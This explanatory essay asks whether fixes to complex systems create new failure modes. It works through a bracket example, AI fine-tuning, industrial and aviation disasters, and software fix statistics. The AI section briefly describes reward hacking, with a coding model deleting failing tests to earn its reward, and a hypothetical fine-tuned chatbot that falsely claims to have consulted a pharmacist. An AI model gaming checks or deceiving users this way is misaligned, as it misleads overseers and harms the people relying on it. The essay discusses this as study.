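# Whether corrective redesigns of complex systems create new failure modes

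## What counts as a corrective redesign, and what counts as a new failure mode?

A corrective redesign changes a product, process or program to remove a known fault. Engineers have long worried that such changes introduce new faults. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) share this worry because they often retrain models to stop unwanted behavior.

A steel bracket holds a pump against a thin metal panel inside a vehicle. After about a year, vibration from the road cracks the bracket at its bend. An engineer doubles the thickness of the steel from 3 mm to 6 mm, and the bracket stops cracking. Some months later the panel, which the engineer had not changed, starts to crack around the bolts.

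The force on the panel is roughly the mass hanging from it times the acceleration of the shaking. The pump weighs 2.5 kg and the old bracket 1.5 kg, and the hardest jolts accelerate them at 50 metres per second squared, so the panel had to withstand 4 × 50 = 200 newtons. It can withstand 250 newtons repeatedly without damage, which left a margin of 50 newtons between what it could withstand and what it had to. The new bracket weighs 3 kg, so the force rises to 5.5 × 50 = 275 newtons, 25 more than the panel can withstand repeatedly.

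### Fault, failure and failure mode

Everyday English uses "fault" and "failure" almost interchangeably, and technical definitions of them differ. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a fault as an inability to perform as required, due to an internal state, and a failure as the event that results in a fault (entry *fault*, 2015). *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) instead treats a fault as a cause of failure. A fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The error may disappear, and the system fails only if the error spreads until users stop getting correct service.

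The causal usage fits a redesign better because a redesign targets causes. In the vehicle, the fault is a bend too thin for the vibration, the error is an unnoticed hairline crack, and the failure occurs when the pump drops.

A failure mode is the manner in which a failure occurs. Electropedia's examples include a valve that "does not open", an engine that "does not start" and, for software, a timer that runs out too early. Whether two failures share a mode depends on the level at which the system is described, since, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A driver sees the same failure mode in both versions of the vehicle, because the pump comes loose in each, while a mechanic sees a cracked bracket in one and a cracked panel in the other. The repair for one does nothing for the other. Anyone who counts new failure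 modes therefore has to say at what level they are counting, and the mechanic's level is usually the useful one for judging a redesign.

A corrective change is a change to a design, process or training procedure intended to remove a known fault. Using thinner steel to save money or adding a second pump to increase capacity would not qualify, because neither is meant to fix a fault, although either might also cause a new failure. People often bundle a correction with other changes, which makes it hard to tell whether the correction caused a later failure.

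Avižienis and colleagues treat every modification of a system in use, including repairs, as development. A repair can therefore go wrong in any way the original design could. They state explicitly that removing one fault may introduce another.

### Five outcomes of a fix

Engineers have seen all five outcomes below in real systems, but the bracket is enough to tell them apart. One fix can have several at once.

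If the thicker bracket stops cracking and everything else on the vehicle works as it did before, the engineer has made a *clean fix*. Engineers aim for this with every corrective change, but collections of engineering stories contain few clean fixes, partly because there is little to write about them.

In an *incomplete fix*, part of the original fault remains. For example, a redesigned bracket might no longer crack at the bend but still crack at a weld subject to the same vibration.

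An *unmasked fault* existed before the fix. Suppose the pump's bearing wears out after two years, although its maker promised ten. Nobody knew, because the bracket always cracked after one year and mechanics replaced the pump along with it. Once the bracket lasts, pumps stay in service long enough for their bearings to fail. Avižienis and colleagues would call the bearing's fault dormant until then. Software testers use the term defect masking, which ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, defines in its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* as one defect preventing the detection of another.

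A *regression* is the loss, after a change, of something that worked before it. Suppose the 6 mm bracket covers the pump's drain plug, so a mechanic who used to drain the pump in five minutes now has to unbolt the bracket first. That is a regression, even though nothing has broken. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions*, written for users of the core of the Linux operating system, similarly defines a regression as something that ran fine on one version but works worse, or not at all, on a newer one. It adds that both versions must have a similar configuration. Likewise, comparing the old bracket on smooth roads with the new one on rough roads would not show whether the redesign had caused a regression.

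The cracked panel is a *new failure mode*, a way of failing that was absent or negligibly rare before the change.

Whether a redesign created a failure mode or exposed an old weakness depends on what the part was required to do. The bearing's maker promised ten years, which the bearing could never have delivered, so its fault was there from the start. The panel had to withstand 200 newtons and did so with room to spare, so it had no fault until the redesign's heavy bracket raised the load to 275 newtons. One could object that the panel was always too weak for 275 newtons, but every part is too weak for some load, so by that reasoning almost no failure mode would ever be new. This is a judgement, and Avižienis and colleagues allow for that when they define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

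The terms "regression" and "new failure mode" overlap. If a panel held for years but cracks after a redesign, the crack is both. "Regression" refers to what users have lost, while "new failure mode" refers to how the system now fails. The difference matters in practice because repeating an old test after the change can catch a loss only if someone thought to test for it earlier, which is unlikely if the panel had never cracked.

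Testers check a fix in two ways. They repeat the tests that failed before the correction, which ISTQB calls confirmation testing, to see whether the fix is incomplete. They also run regression tests on the unchanged areas to look for defects that the change has introduced or uncovered, though a test result alone doesn't show which of the two a defect is. No fixed number of regression tests is always enough. According to a note in the 2013 international standard on software testing, reproduced in the entry *regression testing* from the software-testing company imbus, whether a set of regression tests is sufficient depends on the item being tested and on what people have changed in it.

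### A new failure mode is not the same as more harm

"A new failure mode appeared" is a claim about the list of ways in which a system can fail. "The system became less safe" is a claim about how much harm all the entries on the list do together. IEEE's *Failure Modes*, from the engineers' professional association, describes each mode as having its own causes, its own probability and its own consequences. To compare a system before and after a fix, one multiplies the frequency of each mode by the harm that one such failure does, and adds up the products:

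total harm = (frequency of mode 1 × harm per failure) + (frequency of mode 2 × harm per failure) + …

In an invented example, 200 brackets crack among 10,000 vehicles in one year without the fix. With the fix, 5 brackets still crack because it is slightly incomplete, and 20 panels crack on the vehicles that use the roughest roads. Harm, including injuries, is measured in dollars. In an ordinary delivery van, a cracked panel costs more to repair than a cracked bracket but does no worse damage.

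| Delivery van | Failures before | Failures after | Harm per failure | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket cracks | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Panel cracks | 0 | 20 | 3,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| All modes | 200 | 25 | | 200,000 | 65,000 |

The fix added a failure mode but cut total harm by about two thirds. In a vehicle with the same pump and bracket but a fuel line behind the panel, a cracked panel would sometimes start a fire.

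| Vehicle with a fuel line | Failures before | Failures after | Harm per failure | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket cracks | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Panel cracks | 0 | 20 | 30,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| All modes | 200 | 25 | | 200,000 | 605,000 |

The number of failures again drops from 200 to 25, but harm triples. At these frequencies, the break-even cost of a cracked panel is 9,750 dollars, because 20 cracked panels would then cost 195,000 dollars, which is what the stronger bracket saves. Someone who only counted failures would have accepted the redesign for both vehicles, and someone who ruled out any new failure mode would have rejected it for both.

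A redesign can also make a system less safe without creating a new failure mode, by making an existing one more frequent.

The calculation has weaknesses. The bracket's figures come from years of repair records, while the panel's figures, when someone has to decide, are a guess about something that has never happened. Some harms also can't be converted into dollars. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its cost exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude, "or even incommensurably", and many engineers would rather cap the probability of such failures than trade them against cheaper repairs. Whether a failure gives warning also matters. A routine service may reveal a crack in an exposed bracket but probably won't reveal one behind a bolted panel.

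### The specification, the need and the unit

Suppose the engineer's drawing specifies 6 mm of steel of a certain grade, and an inspector measures the new bracket, tests the steel and finds both correct. This is *verification*, which checks that the bracket matches its specification. *Validation* checks that it is fit for its use, and there the bracket fails, because the drawing left out the load on the panel. Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" more narrowly, for checking the specification itself, but they also note that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to users, and that people may recognise the omission only after the damage.

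A corrective redesign is especially prone to meeting its specification while still causing harm, because the specification usually comes from the original complaint. A redesigned part can meet the requirement that "the bracket must not crack" and still cause a problem elsewhere in the system. Re-validation, which means gathering evidence that the changed system still does what its users need, safely, therefore has to cover more than the original complaint.

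A design also differs from the units a factory builds to it. Electropedia's entry *failure cause* (2024) lists specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation and maintenance as possible origins of a failure's cause. Suppose the engineer learns from the cracked panels and settles on 4.5 mm. The bracket now weighs 2.25 kg and the panel has to withstand 237.5 newtons, within its limit of 250. But if the steel mill delivers a batch that is 15 per cent too thick, those brackets weigh about 2.6 kg and the force exceeds 254 newtons. The panel would have held easily if the old 3 mm bracket had been 15 per cent too heavy.

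Software doesn't have this problem with copies, because every copy of a program is identical. Avižienis and colleagues say that software is tested only for development faults, while hardware is tested mainly for production faults. This division applies less clearly to AI models.

### How developers make and change an AI model

The models discussed here are mostly language models, the kind behind chatbots. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for using them to predict what comes next in a text. A training procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand.

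*Pre-training*, the first stage, has the model predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If it gave that word a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. The training procedure then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the penalty, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After a vast number of these steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its developers don't want it to produce.

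*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour. In its simplest form, developers collect requests with good answers, often a few thousand, and run the same training procedure on them. The weights start from their pre-trained values and shift until answers like the examples become more likely.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no example answers. The model produces several answers to a request, and a *reward signal* gives each one a score. The procedure then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a program that checks a calculation, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The method depends on the score measuring the right thing. A coding model rewarded whenever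 the tests pass can earn the reward by deleting the tests that fail. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted, much as the 6 mm bracket passed inspection without serving its purpose.

Before release, developers evaluate the model on sets of questions and tasks. The most informative test is a held-out evaluation, which nobody used to choose or train the change being tested. If developers train on a list of bad requests and then test on the same list, they mainly learn whether the training worked on those requests.

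Developers therefore usually correct a model by training it further on new examples or with a new reward. They can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's standing instructions or put a filter around it. The five outcomes apply to models too. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous advice on doses of medicine, and developers might fine-tune it to try to make it decline and refer people to a pharmacist.

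- Clean fix: it declines the dangerous requests and is otherwise as good as before.
- Incomplete fix: it declines in English but still gives the advice in Portuguese.
- Unmasked fault: the old model answered from memory, while the new one first looks things up in a drug database, and a long-standing weakness in reading tables now produces wrong warnings.
- Regression: it no longer tells a parent the dose printed on a packet of ordinary painkillers, which it used to get right.
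- New failure mode: it starts to assure people, falsely, that it has spoken to their pharmacist.

An engineer who thickens a bracket at least knows which part has changed. Fine-tuning a language model can shift weights throughout it, and the model uses the same weights to answer questions about medicine, law and cookery, so the developer can't isolate the change to one part.

The distinction between a design and its units also needs adjusting. Every copy of the finished weights is identical, as with any software, but training runs differ. A *training run* is one execution of the training procedure, with its own random seed (the number that fixes its chance elements) and its own order of data. If developers run the same procedure twice with different seeds, they generally get two different sets of weights. In that respect, the procedure is like a design drawing, and each run is like a unit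 built from it.

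## What happened when engineers corrected known faults?

Unlike the bracket and the pharmacist chatbot, the five corrections below are real. The first four went wrong, and the last, a new joint for the Space Shuttle's boosters, held for 110 flights.

### Flixborough, 1974

Nypro, a chemical company, made an ingredient of nylon at Flixborough in eastern England. In one part of the plant, air bubbled through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a row of six steel reactors. The cyclohexane was at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm², nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran downhill through the row. Short pipes 28 inches wide joined the reactors, and each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated steel sleeve that flexes as hot metal expands.

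On 27 March 1974 workers found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of an official court of inquiry, describes a crack about six feet long in the reactor's outer shell. Staff had earlier sprayed cooling water over the reactor to dilute small leaks, and nitrates in the water caused the crack. Nypro's managers hadn't known that nitrates can crack steel that is under stress.

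The managers met the next morning and decided to remove Reactor 5, bridge the gap with a pipe and run the plant on the other five. They thought of the bridge as a routine plumbing job. The works engineer had left earlier in the year, and nobody remaining on site knew enough mechanical engineering to correct them. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe in stock was 20 inches. Reactor 6 stood lower than Reactor 4, so the fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg with two bends, working from a chalk drawing on the workshop floor. Staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could withstand the pressure, but nobody calculated whether the bent pipe could.

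The bends mattered because of how pressure pushes on a pipe. At each bellows the push equals the pressure P times the bellows' cross-section A, which came to about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the pushes at the two ends act along the same line and cancel. In the dog-leg they acted along parallel lines a distance 2e apart, so they tried to turn the pipe. Only sideways forces F at the two bellows, a distance 2L apart, could balance them:

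F × 2L = P × A × 2e, so F = P × A × e / L

The court put the sideways force on the bellows at about 2.8 tonnes. Bellows flex lengthways and aren't designed to take any sideways force. In the original plant, each bellows sat between two reactors. After the change, a pipe sat between two bellows, resting on scaffold poles, with nothing to hold it down or stop it moving sideways. The bellows manufacturer's guide warned against exactly this arrangement, with diagrams, but nobody at Nypro consulted it.

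Nypro tested the bypass by filling the plant with nitrogen at 4 kg/cm². Staff found a leak, rewelded the pipe and tested it again at 4 and then at 9 kg/cm². These tests showed that the bypass didn't leak at slightly above its working pressure, but they couldn't show how strong it was, and the plant's safety valves didn't open until the pressure reached 11 kg/cm². The British Standard called for a test at 1.3 times the "design pressure", preferably with water. The court complained that this phrase was ambiguous. The test pressure should have been 11.4 kg/cm² if the phrase meant the working pressure, or 14.3 kg/cm² if it meant the safety-valve setting. The court thought that a test above the safety-valve setting would almost certainly have broken the bypass and so prevented the disaster.

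The plant restarted on 1 April and ran for two months without trouble from the bypass. At the end of May Nypro shut it down to repair a leak elsewhere. On 1 June, as operators were reheating the plant, the bellows buckled sideways, the pipe folded at a welded corner and both bellows tore open. Cyclohexane poured out of two 28-inch holes and turned to vapour, and the cloud exploded within about a minute. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

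The reason the bypass failed that day is less certain. Investigators heated a replica to 160°C, and its bellows buckled at 9.8 kg/cm² but stayed gas-tight, bursting only at 14.6. The court believed that the pressure on the last shift had reached about 9.2, which careful operators could properly have allowed. Its own expert's figures showed that a complete rupture at that pressure was possible but improbable. The court still accepted a rupture at that pressure as the explanation because the main alternative, an earlier explosion at a nearby pipe, required a long chain of improbable events.

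According to Turney (2024), in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the chemist Ralph King later suggested another explanation, that water had met hot cyclohexane and boiled suddenly. Tests for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, published in 2001, produced a pressure jump of almost 4 bar this way, enough to exceed the plant's safety-valve setting. Teng-yang, Sollows and Venart, in *Froude Modeling of the Flixborough “By-pass” Pipe*, wrote 25 years after the disaster that no explanation had been accepted that did not involve excessive pressure. The dispute hardly changes how the redesign should be judged, since King himself thought a soundly built plant would probably have survived the jump.

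The bypass removed the leaking reactor, as the managers intended, but it created a new failure mode. The fix could easily have been incomplete as well, because the managers restarted the plant without inspecting the other five reactors or knowing why the leaking one had cracked.

### Debian's OpenSSL package, 2006 to 2008

Debian is a free operating system whose volunteers adapt and distribute other people's programs. One of these programs is OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections and generates the secret keys for them. OpenSSL derives the keys from a pool of unpredictable data so that nobody can guess them.

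OpenSSL's random number generator originally read memory before anything had been stored there. This is usually a mistake, and although it was harmless here, it triggered warnings when programmers used tools such as Valgrind and Purify to check programs that relied on the generator. Richard Kettlewell reported the problem in April 2006 in the Debian bug report *valgrind-clean the RNG*.

Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, traced the warnings to two identical lines of code, each of which mixed the contents of a block of memory into the pool. As a careful maintainer should, he consulted OpenSSL's own developers. *The perils of security tools*, a mailing-list message, quotes his question, in which he proposed removing both lines but added that "I have no idea what effect this really has". One developer, Ulf Möller, favoured the removal, according to a later post by Andres P (2010).

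The lines were identical but did different jobs. One mixed in whatever was already in memory, which contributed little. The other mixed in the seed, the unpredictable data on which every key depended, and without that line almost none of the seed reached the pool. Hudson (2008) explained in *The actual change* that reviewers missed this because they were looking at a diff, a listing of changed lines, which made it easy to overlook how different the surrounding code was in the two places.

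After the change, keys varied only with the type of computer and the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,767 that the operating system gives each running program. The Debian Wiki lists three types of computer, which makes 3 × 32,767 = 98,301 possible streams of random numbers. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives 294,912 keys for each key size. That is exactly 9 × 32,768, so Heninger evidently counted more configurations separately. A sound generator with 128 bits of unpredictable data has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible streams. An attacker who can try a thousand keys a second can try 98,301 in under two minutes.

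The change stopped the warnings, which was the obvious test. Debian's keys continued to work, and each stream of numbers, taken alone, would still have looked random. The fault could be found only by comparing many keys. If process IDs were spread evenly, a little over 200 computers of the same type, each making one key of the same kind, would have had an even chance of producing two identical keys. The reasoning is the same as for shared birthdays in a classroom. Such a comparison takes little effort, but someone has to suspect that keys might repeat.

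*New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) announced the fault, which Luciano Bello had discovered, on 13 May 2008. It dated the first vulnerable version to September 2006, so the fault had been in circulation for 20 months. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an account by someone else who found the fault almost a year before the announcement but didn't report it.

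Restoring the code did not fix the weak keys already generated, some of which people had copied to computers that didn't run Debian. The fault also compromised good keys. DSA, a method of signing data, uses a new secret number for every signature, and anyone who can guess that number can work out the key. Weimer therefore told users to distrust every DSA key they had used for signing on an affected system, wherever they had made it.

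Many people were slow to replace vulnerable keys. For *When Private Keys are Public* (2009), Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. About 30 per cent of the servers vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable nearly six months later. In *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* (2024), Böck reported finding hundreds of email-signing setups still using such keys in early 2024.

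Guessable keys were both a regression and a new failure mode. It is unusually clear in this case that the correction did more total harm than the original fault, which had irritated programmers and perhaps wasted a few hours of their time.

### The PW1100G's compressor seal, 2018

Pratt & Whitney's PW1100G engine powers many Airbus A320neo airliners. Its high-pressure compressor has a knife-edge seal at the back, where thin ridges on the spinning hub run very close to a fixed surface to limit air leakage. Pratt told the aviation news outlet AIN (2018) that it had changed the engine in mid-2017 to make this seal more durable. Engines with the change began carrying passengers in December. By 12 February, four of them had shut down in flight or forced pilots to abandon a take-off.

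EASA (2018), the European aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive on 9 February. It identified the affected engines as those numbered P770450 or later, which had the modified hub, and said investigators were still looking for the root cause. It also warned that both engines of an aircraft might shut down. Twin-engined airliners are safe partly because two engines rarely fail at once for unrelated reasons, but a faulty change made to both engines can cause them to fail together.

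In *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines (IAE) Turbofan Engines* (November 2018), the FAA, the US regulator, attributed the shutdowns to failed knife-edge seals. It ordered airlines to replace three kinds of part that affected the seal's durability: an air seal assembly in the case behind the compressor, and two kinds of vane assembly in the turbine. All three are stationary, unlike the spinning hub, and the FAA did not explain how they wore out the seal. It limited the order to 165 serial numbers because it didn't know of any earlier engine with these parts, so replacing them looks much like undoing the change. The FAA called the replacement an interim measure because the manufacturer was still developing a permanent one.

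Only Pratt gives the purpose of the original modification. If its description is correct, a change meant to make the seal last longer made it fail sooner. The regulators don't describe Pratt's tests, so it is impossible to say which test missed the fault. Testing a few engines can easily miss a fault that affects only some of them. If one modified engine in ten fails early, a single test engine has a nine in ten chance of not failing early.

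Undoing the change also caused problems. Hawaiian Airlines told the FAA that neither the engine's makers nor its repair shops recorded the three part numbers individually, so an airline would struggle to prove that it had complied. The FAA replied that checking was the airline's job. EASA had to republish its revised directive in April because the revision had added an engine model by mistake.

Engines with the modification shut down more readily than engines without it, so the change caused a regression. It is less clear whether it also created a new failure mode. A shutdown was not a new kind of failure for the pilot, because any engine can shut down. A mechanic would count it as new if the revised seal failed differently from the original, but not if it failed in the same way sooner, and the directives don't show which happened.

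### Boeing's 737 MAX, 2016 to 2020

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When its nose points steeply upwards relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack), the engine housings produce lift and tilt the nose further up. The pilot's control column then becomes easier to pull back, but certification rules require it to become harder. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

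The first version of MCAS acted only in unusually tight turns at high speed, when the aircraft measured both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, close to a stall, and extended MCAS to deal with that. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the tail has less effect in slower air, and dropped the g-force condition because an aircraft can approach a stall without a high g-force.

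Each step made sense as an answer to the handling problem. Together, they allowed a false angle-of-attack reading to trigger MCAS in ordinary flight with the flaps up, and MCAS could now move the tail about four times as far as before. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. It could also act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation rather than to the total movement. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the extension, but key certification engineers said they had not known.

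Boeing had considered an unwanted activation and tested it in a simulator. It rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the tail moving on its own, but not the bad sensor behind the movement. The bad sensor would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the test pilots had fewer problems to handle at once than airline pilots would.

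On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different readings. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain raised it again. This happened more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

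Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots that they could switch off the motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so after another false reading, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

MCAS introduced a new failure mode. On earlier 737s, a bad angle-of-attack sensor could cause false warnings and confusing instrument readings, which seriously distracted the pilots but left them in control of the tail. The sensors were no less reliable on the MAX, but Boeing made MCAS depend on one of them, so a wrong reading could have far worse consequences. Similarly, the heavier bracket put more load on an unchanged panel.

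The worldwide grounding that followed allowed a much more thorough correction. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. Boeing also made the aircraft's two flight-control computers check each other. This addressed a separate computer fault that FAA pilots had tested in a simulator in June 2019, when they found that recovery could take too long. A later review found wires so close together that a short circuit could have moved the tail, so Boeing separated them.

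FAA pilots flew the revised MAX for three days in the summer of 2020. Airline pilots of varying experience, from several countries, then tried the new procedures and training in simulators. These trials addressed the earlier assumption about how pilots would react. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020 but required airlines to revise their training, test the sensors on each aircraft and fly it once before it carried passengers. The MAX has since flown for years without another accident attributed to MCAS, so the redesign appears to have fixed the fault without creating a new one.

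### The Space Shuttle's booster joint, 1986 to 2011

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were too long to transport whole, so workers in Florida assembled each motor from four segments. At each of the three joints, a steel tongue fitted into a groove. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap, and putty protected them from the burning fuel. At ignition, the pressure made the casing bulge, which opened the gap slightly, and the rings had to spring outwards within a fraction of a second to keep it sealed.

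On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in the space shuttle Challenger's right-hand booster. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the joint's rubber seals spring back more slowly when cold. The presidential commission blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to temperature, dimensions, reuse and several other factors.

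The commission also described an earlier correction that had probably made the same joint worse. Technicians checked the O-rings by pumping gas between them. Engineers worried that the putty might hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the test pressure, eventually to 200 pounds per square inch. This made the check more reliable, but the test gas could blow holes in the putty, and hot gas could later reach the rings through those holes. In the first nine flights, with lower test pressures, inspectors had found one damaged or leaking ring in these joints. After the increase, they found such problems on more than half of the flights.

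NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, then redesigned the joint. They added a metal lip to the tongue, which hooked over the edge of the groove and stopped the gap from opening so far. They put a third O-ring behind the lip. They replaced the putty with rubber insulation that had a glued, J-shaped flap, which the motor's pressure pushed shut. Electric heaters kept the joint warm. The redesign dealt with the movement, the gas path and the cold separately, so the joint no longer depended on one pair of rings springing back in time.

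The commission had asked for tests that resembled a real launch as closely as possible and covered the full range of temperatures. Engineers began with short joint sections and worked up to complete motors, firing five for their full duration before the next flight. For the last firing, they deliberately damaged the insulation and seals so that hot gas would reach parts it should never touch. This let them see how much margin remained when a joint was built imperfectly, which a test of a flawless joint could not show.

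The tests also revealed a new fault. After the second firing, in December 1987, engineers found that a redesigned ring in the nozzle had broken up. They switched to a different design and delayed the launch.

Shuttles flew 110 times with the new joint, from September 1988 to July 2011, and no booster joint failed. The old design had lost one Shuttle in 25 flights. If the new joint had been as dangerous, the chance of 110 flights without a loss would have been 0.96¹¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. This record is good evidence that the new joint was safer but weak evidence that it was almost perfectly safe, because a design that fails on average once in 37 flights has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 110 without a failure.

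The recovered boosters provide better evidence. They parachuted into the sea after each flight, so engineers could inspect them for damage that had not caused a failure. In 1996 they found for the first time that hot gas had got past the glued flap, though not past the O-ring behind it. The likely cause was a new adhesive and cleaning fluid, chosen to meet environmental rules. The boosters assigned to the next flight used the same adhesive, so NASA replaced them. The joint redesign counts as a clean fix, but engineers had to keep inspecting the joints for it to remain one.

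### What the five have in common

In all but two cases, the correction gave a part a new function. Bellows had to resist sideways force, a sensor gained control over the tail, and a strip of glue had to keep out burning gas. The Debian change instead removed a function, because nobody realised that the line of code performed it. The PW1100G case is unclear because the FAA named the parts without explaining how they caused the damage.

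The successful redesign also had new faults. The broken nozzle ring could have become another example of a harmful fix if engineers had first discovered it in flight. Simulator sessions and reviews before the 737 MAX returned to service also found problems that nobody had originally set out to fix. In both programmes, people spent many months looking for faults beyond the original one, while the fleet was grounded and under worldwide scrutiny, whereas Nypro built and started its bypass in four days.

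Haste doesn't explain every failure, though, since Debian's maintainer was under no great pressure and asked for advice before he acted. Early service without trouble is also weak evidence that a redesign is safe. The Flixborough bypass lasted two months, the 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before the first crash, and Debian's faulty code circulated for 20 months.

These five cases can't show how often corrections go wrong. Four of them did, but that reflects the choice of cases. If engineers made 10,000 corrections, someone could pick four failures and one success just as easily whether 100 or 3,000 of the corrections had caused serious new faults. The selection also favours failures that killed people or embarrassed well-known organisations, and it includes no case that depended mainly on differences between individual units, as the failures of the Björk-Shiley heart valve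 and Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone did.

Hindsight is also a problem, because the missing pressure test stands out once investigators know that a pipe buckled. Nobody has counted how many other corrections skipped an equally important test and caused no trouble. Engineers can therefore use these cases to identify checks that may be worth making, but not to estimate how much safer each check makes a redesign.

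## How often does a fix introduce a new fault?

To estimate how often fixes introduce new faults, researchers need a large set of fixes chosen without regard to outcome. Open-source software provides one, because its developers publish every change and often note what it was meant to fix. Most measured rates therefore come from software. They range from about 4 to 24 per cent, but much of that spread arises because researchers counted different things.

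### Operating systems and security holes

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined a sample of post-release fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. According to swreflections' *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause problems such as crashes or corrupted data. However, "incorrect" covers incomplete fixes as well as fixes that caused a new fault, so the rate of new faults must be lower.

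Faults in concurrent code were the hardest to fix, and 39 per cent of those fixes were incorrect. In concurrent code, several parts of a program run at once and can interfere with one another. A programmer typically stops the interference by making one part wait until another has finished. If two parts end up waiting for each other, the program freezes, which may be a new failure mode.

Yin and colleagues also found that 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files in question. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code is risky only if these developers made a smaller share of the correct fixes. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) found that the working practices behind faulty changes depend on one another. A newcomer may also have a tight deadline, for example, and a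 reviewer who doesn't know the code either.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) counts incomplete fixes and new errors separately. Li and Paxson collected more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 security holes in 682 open-source projects, then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same hole or the earlier fix. They found more than one change for 22 per cent of the holes, but in some cases developers had made all the changes within a day, probably because they had split one fix into pieces. Excluding those cases left 440 holes, or 14.2 per cent of the total.

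Li and Paxson read a random 50 of the 440. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, with four cases in both groups. Scaled up, these counts imply that about 7 per cent of security fixes are incomplete and about 5 per cent introduce an error. The second estimate is based on only 17 cases, so with sampling error alone the true figure could be from about 3 to 7 per cent. Both estimates are probably too low, because developers sometimes repair a bad fix without mentioning it, and problems with the most recent fixes had had little time to appear. Developers typically took a month to repair a new error but half a year to finish an incomplete fix, perhaps because a partly fixed vulnerability causes no visible trouble until someone attacks it.

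Li and Paxson also cite a study by Gu and colleagues, who judged 9 per cent of fixes in three Java projects to be bad. *Software Security Economics* found that developers fixed most security holes in the three applications it covers without ever having to correct the fix. This is compatible with all the rates above, since even at 24 per cent about three fixes in four are correct.

### Chains of regressions in Linux

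A faulty fix needs another fix, which may also be faulty. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a case involving a table of memory addresses for Intel graphics chips. A change meant to correct a start-up problem made computers crash when software used table entries that didn't exist. Developers then limited software to the valid part of the table, which worked on two families of chips, but they got the table's size wrong for another. The correction for that family caused a third regression. One of the graphics driver's main developers wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The last repair came 290 days after the first report.

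Xiao and colleagues collected 1,579 regressions reported in 57 versions of Linux and 1,542 changes that fixed them. Sixty of those changes, or 3.9 per cent, also introduced another regression in the collection. The real rate is probably higher, because a faulty fix counted only if someone reported the new fault to Linux's bug tracker as a regression and the researchers could identify the change that caused it. For 451 of the regressions, they lacked either the change that caused the fault or the change that fixed it.

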